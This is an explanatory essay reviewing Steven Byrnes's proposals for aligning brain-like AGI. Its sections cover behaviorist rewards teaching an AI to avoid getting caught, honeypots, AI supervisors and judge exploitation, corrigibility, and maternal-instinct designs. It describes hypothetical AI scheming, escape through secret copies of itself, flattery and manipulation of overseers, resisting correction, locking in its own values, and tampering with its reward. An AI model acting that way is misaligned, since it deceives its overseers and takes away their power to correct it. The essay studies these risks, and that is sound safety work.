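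Sympathy alone would be dangerous, since an AGI that only wanted people to feel good could put everyone on heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by making the AGI proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. Byrnes reasons that a very weak sympathy drive would do nothing and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should work. He acknowledges that this argument isn't conclusive, and nobody knows what the right strength would be.

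Such an AGI could get around its drives in the ways people do, for instance by coming to care as little about humans as humans do about bacteria. It might also do things people can't, such as altering human brains to make people admire it more intensely.

Byrnes also worries that people may be honest only because they could get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed, but a far more intelligent AI might think of lies that nobody could discover. But he also dreads getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being an honest person, and that an AI could have this kind of pride however powerful it became, if its designers got the setup right. This is encouraging, but his evidence is largely his own introspection.

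The right setup may depend on where the pride comes from. Byrnes imagines a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine expert, either because people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire people who know about it. An AGI that learned honesty in the first way would probably learn to seem honest, since the people it wanted to impress could react only to what they saw. Byrnes therefore prefers the second way, in which an AGI that hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to take pride in explaining them truthfully. He admits that this solution looks crazy and convoluted, and he isn't sure how enjoying something turns into pride.

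The existence of kind people also offers only limited reassurance that a brain-like AGI would be kind. The AGI probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person has neurons, and its drives would copy only the part of the brain's circuitry that neuroscientists had understood. Its designers would need a theory, which nobody has, of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings.

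Raising the AGI in a loving family wouldn't make up for missing drives. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, sometimes with gruesome results. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work for an AGI that already had the right drives, but he expects the effects of any upbringing to weaken as the AGI keeps learning, much as children change their habits after leaving home.

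### Punishing lies, or punishing getting caught

Byrnes thinks both routes need a reward that depends partly on what the AGI is thinking. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, including game scores and models that grade a chatbot's answers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such reward functions will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible, such as taking over the world.

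His reason is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an AI breaks a rule 100 times and its supervisors catch it 95 times. Each violation they catch earns −1, and each one they miss earns +1. If the AI has a single concept of breaking the rule, the average reward is −0.9 and it learns not to break the rule. If it can tell in advance which violations its supervisors will miss, it has two concepts, with a value of −1 for violations they will catch and +1 for those they will miss. Better supervision makes missed violations rarer, but each one is still worth +1.

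So a lot depends on whether the AI can tell them apart. Byrnes points out that a program like MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A capable AI could presumably learn a similar exception about its supervisors, although they have a reason to hide the difference.

Developers can set honeypots, traps in which the AI seems to have an unwatched opportunity to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check, but he expects that punishing an AI caught in one would teach it about traps rather than make it honest. Similarly, a prisoner whom guards punish for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot later leaves the front door open.

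The comparison assumes that the AI has some equivalent of the prisoner's wish for freedom. Byrnes thinks almost any goal would give it one, because the AI could pursue that goal better if it had a secret copy of itself on the internet gathering money and computing power. He accepts that this is not a proof, since training doesn't find every strategy that would increase the reward.

Companies have trained chatbots with behaviorist rewards for years, and although some chatbots have cheated, the training doesn't seem to have made them want to launch coups. Byrnes attributes this to the influence of human text, and adds that training on human feedback usually rewards only short tasks. He also considers MONA, a training method that doesn't credit an action with the rewards that follow it, but he rules it out mainly because he thinks it would make the AI less capable. That may be a good reason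 to expect developers not to use MONA, but it doesn't show that MONA would fail to prevent scheming.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) uses a thought experiment to explain why a reward that responds to thoughts might do better. An all-powerful being called Omega offers to give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody else will ever know. He refuses because he would know, and the thought would hurt. Suppose the tea is worth 1 and the thought of the aliens is worth −50. Secrecy protects him from other people's anger but doesn't change the −50. An AI with a behaviorist reward would get only the 1, because its reward doesn't respond to its thoughts.

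Byrnes also suggests why people don't unlearn their compassion for those they never meet. The brain's learned detector for people updates only when the innate detectors sense someone who is actually there. At other times, it still responds to thoughts but doesn't learn from them. If he is right, someone can learn compassion from their family, apply it to the aliens and not lose it through years of thinking about distant strangers. An AGI's designers could similarly choose when each drive learns.

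One reader asked whether any imperfect reward of this kind would fail in the same way, since the AGI could learn to avoid only the thoughts that got it into trouble. Byrnes partly agreed. He believes that curiosity, for example, which depends on what an agent is thinking, makes the problem worse. He also says he has struggled to explain exactly how rewards that respond to thoughts escape his own argument. He could avoid the −50 at Omega's button by not thinking about the aliens. So these rewards give the learner a reason to hide a bad act from itself, even though they make it less useful to hide the act from other people.

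### A stronger supervisor

The first of Byrnes's two hopes from 2020 was a stronger supervisor, which other AIs might provide. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter as the agent does. Many fast copies of a trusted AI could help people train a slightly more capable one, which would then help train the next.

Byrnes objects to using AIs to supervise other AIs because, unless designers have already solved the problem, the supervisors will be scheming too. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader suggested starting with a human who isn't scheming and using each trustworthy assistant to oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written, but he doubts the approach for other reasons.

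He gives some of them in *Foom & Doom 2*. Suppose an AGI has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI can't just check one decision in a thousand, because each decision depends on everything the AGI has learned, and judging it would mean repeating most of the six months' work. If the weaker AI instead learns alongside the AGI, it will meet the same new ideas, which might change its goals as well as the AGI's.

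The first objection is strong, but the second is less certain, because Byrnes himself says that learning a fact doesn't by itself change what a learner wants. In his example, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala doesn't change anyone's desires.

Internal readings could also strengthen the supervisor. Byrnes has suggested adding 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, so that programmers could see roughly what the AGI was thinking about. He wouldn't use these in the reward, so the AGI would gain nothing directly by fooling them. But if the programmers retrained the AGI whenever they saw something worrying, it would again benefit from thoughts that didn't show up in the readings.

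The reader who questioned Byrnes in 2025 had suggested a language model as the judge. Byrnes expects an AGI to Goodhart it. Developers already use models to grade chatbots, but this works because they also keep the chatbot close to what it was before. Roughly, the training maximises

score − β × change

where "change" measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones, and β sets the cost of moving. Suppose a helpful answer scores 8 with a change of 5, while the word "bean" over and over happens to score 10 with a change of 50. If β is 0.1, the helpful answer gets 7.5 and the beans get 5. If β is 0, the beans win.

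A brain-like AGI starts with no useful behaviour, so keeping it close to its starting point would leave it "writhing around", in Byrnes's words. It has to move far from there to learn anything, and then nothing keeps it away from the judge's mistakes. He thinks the result would be much worse than beans, because a powerful learner could exploit those mistakes with competent plans. The designers could penalise anything unfamiliar to the judge, but that would also penalise good new ideas.

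*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* proposes giving a language model a brain-like structure instead. The model suggests several next thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra outputs from the same network act as Thought Assessors and score each thought for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. A human-written function then combines each thought's scores into a single number. The model keeps the best thought if its number is positive, and acts on it if the number is very high and the thought proposes an action.

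Other AIs would label the training examples, so the assessors could learn about situations that no brainstem could understand. The assessors' training would begin while the model was still learning from text. The post claims that fine-tuning a finished model can't reliably hold it to one character, since people find prompts that make it ignore its training.

This partly avoids Byrnes's objection, because the model gets its abilities from text and the scores only choose among thoughts it already has. Picking the best of five thoughts will exploit the assessors' mistakes much less than picking the best of a million. But once the model is in use, no ground truth corrects the assessors, so their mistakes could last indefinitely. If developers also trained the model for years to raise its own scores, they would bring back the pressure that Byrnes describes. The post reports no experiments.

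### A learner that accepts correction

AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it helps people correct it or shut it down. Christiano argued in 2017 that such an AI wouldn't have to be perfect at first. If it mostly wanted to help, it would want people to find and fix its remaining flaws, and each repair would make it more helpful. He described a "broad basin of attraction", a wide range of starting points from which an AI would improve in this way.

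An AI could shrink its errors through repeated correction if it recognised them as errors. Byrnes doubts that it would recognise mistakes about what people want or how to communicate with them. For example, an AI might come to think that people want whatever it can persuade them to want. It would then persuade them and count their agreement as a success, so its error could grow while it sincerely tried to help. This argument is convincing about some kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show that an AI is likely to make them.

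Byrnes's 2026 notes are harsher. An AGI that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. In a dialogue in the notes, a pessimist dismisses the basin as "wishful thinking". Byrnes himself judges corrigibility "strictly worse and harder" than his favourite plan, to build an AGI with the temperament of a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd. This AGI would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and tell people its conclusions, even if they didn't want to hear them.

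He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the other plans seem worse. People might ignore the AGI's advice, or the AGI might care so much about the future that it would escape and act on the advice itself. So it would still need some reluctance to take control, which is a large part of what designers want from corrigibility.

Yudkowsky has argued that an AI with ambitious goals for the future will naturally resist correction, because correction gets in the way of those goals. Byrnes thinks an AI could also care about how it behaves along the way, just as a person can pursue an ambitious career and sincerely want to be a good friend. A commenter on *Reward function design* recommends a mathematical method for changing an AI's goal so that the AI stays useful but lets people shut it down. The method assumes that the AI judges its actions only by what they cause, and it works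 best if the AI aims at the reward itself. Byrnes would be wary of an AI that aims at reward, because it has a reason to tamper with that reward.

An AGI willing to accept correction at first might also change its mind. Suppose it has learned to dislike harming people, and then someone invents a way to copy human minds into computers. The AGI has to decide whether the copies are people. If it is still learning from human labels, it can influence the labellers or exploit their mistakes. If it has stopped, it must rely on a concept of "people" it formed before the question arose, which may no longer match what its designers intended. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution.

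The AGI might also make the choice itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, so his brain has never had the chance to reward him for smoking. An AGI could avoid its overseers' corrections in the same way, or edit its own code to stop its values from changing. This value lock-in would be good if the AGI had good values at the time. Designers might try to stop the learning after the AGI had come to value honesty but before it discovered flattery. Byrnes doubts they would get the chance, because he expects the AGI to learn to seem honest first.

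### Could people be the brainstem for AI?

*Alignment as Neural Integration* proposes treating AI as a new layer of cortex governed by human emotion. It cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain that connects reasoning with feeling. These patients can still analyse their options, but they make terrible decisions in real life. The proposal concludes that human values should influence an AI's thinking from the start, instead of being used to check its answers. It also recommends a better interface than a chat window, one that would track what a person values and warn them when the AI's suggestions conflict with those values.

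That might well be an improvement on chat windows, but people couldn't do what the brainstem does. The steering subsystem reacts to thoughts almost immediately, whereas people see only part of what an AI does, often long afterwards, and the AI can flatter or threaten them. A superintelligent AI also wouldn't share a body with its overseers, so it might not need them.

The view that the brain is a single agent could apply to an AGI's learner and the reward function in its code. But it doesn't cover a human overseer, who would be a separate agent that the AGI could mislead and whose aims it could frustrate. So even if Byrnes is right that no part of the brain deceives another, an AGI with the same design could still deceive the people in charge of it.

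In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wanted AIs to keep caring about people after they became more capable than us, though he admitted he didn't know how to achieve this. LeCun replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what he himself had been proposing for years.

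In Byrnes's terms, this is a social-instinct AGI with one drive made stronger. The baby influences its mother by crying, but the crying matters to her because of her own steering subsystem. People could be in the baby's position only if someone had already built the mother's drive into the AI, and nobody knows how to do that.

The maternal drive can also go wrong. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, because the chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls set off the same response as a nest full of its own young. An AI might also find something that satisfied its maternal drive better than real people did. Even a devoted mother overrules her baby many times a day, which is fine because the baby will grow up. An AI that saw people as permanent babies might keep them safe and happy but never let them decide anything important. Byrnes's design would need Approval Reward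 as well as sympathy to make the AI care whether people minded this.
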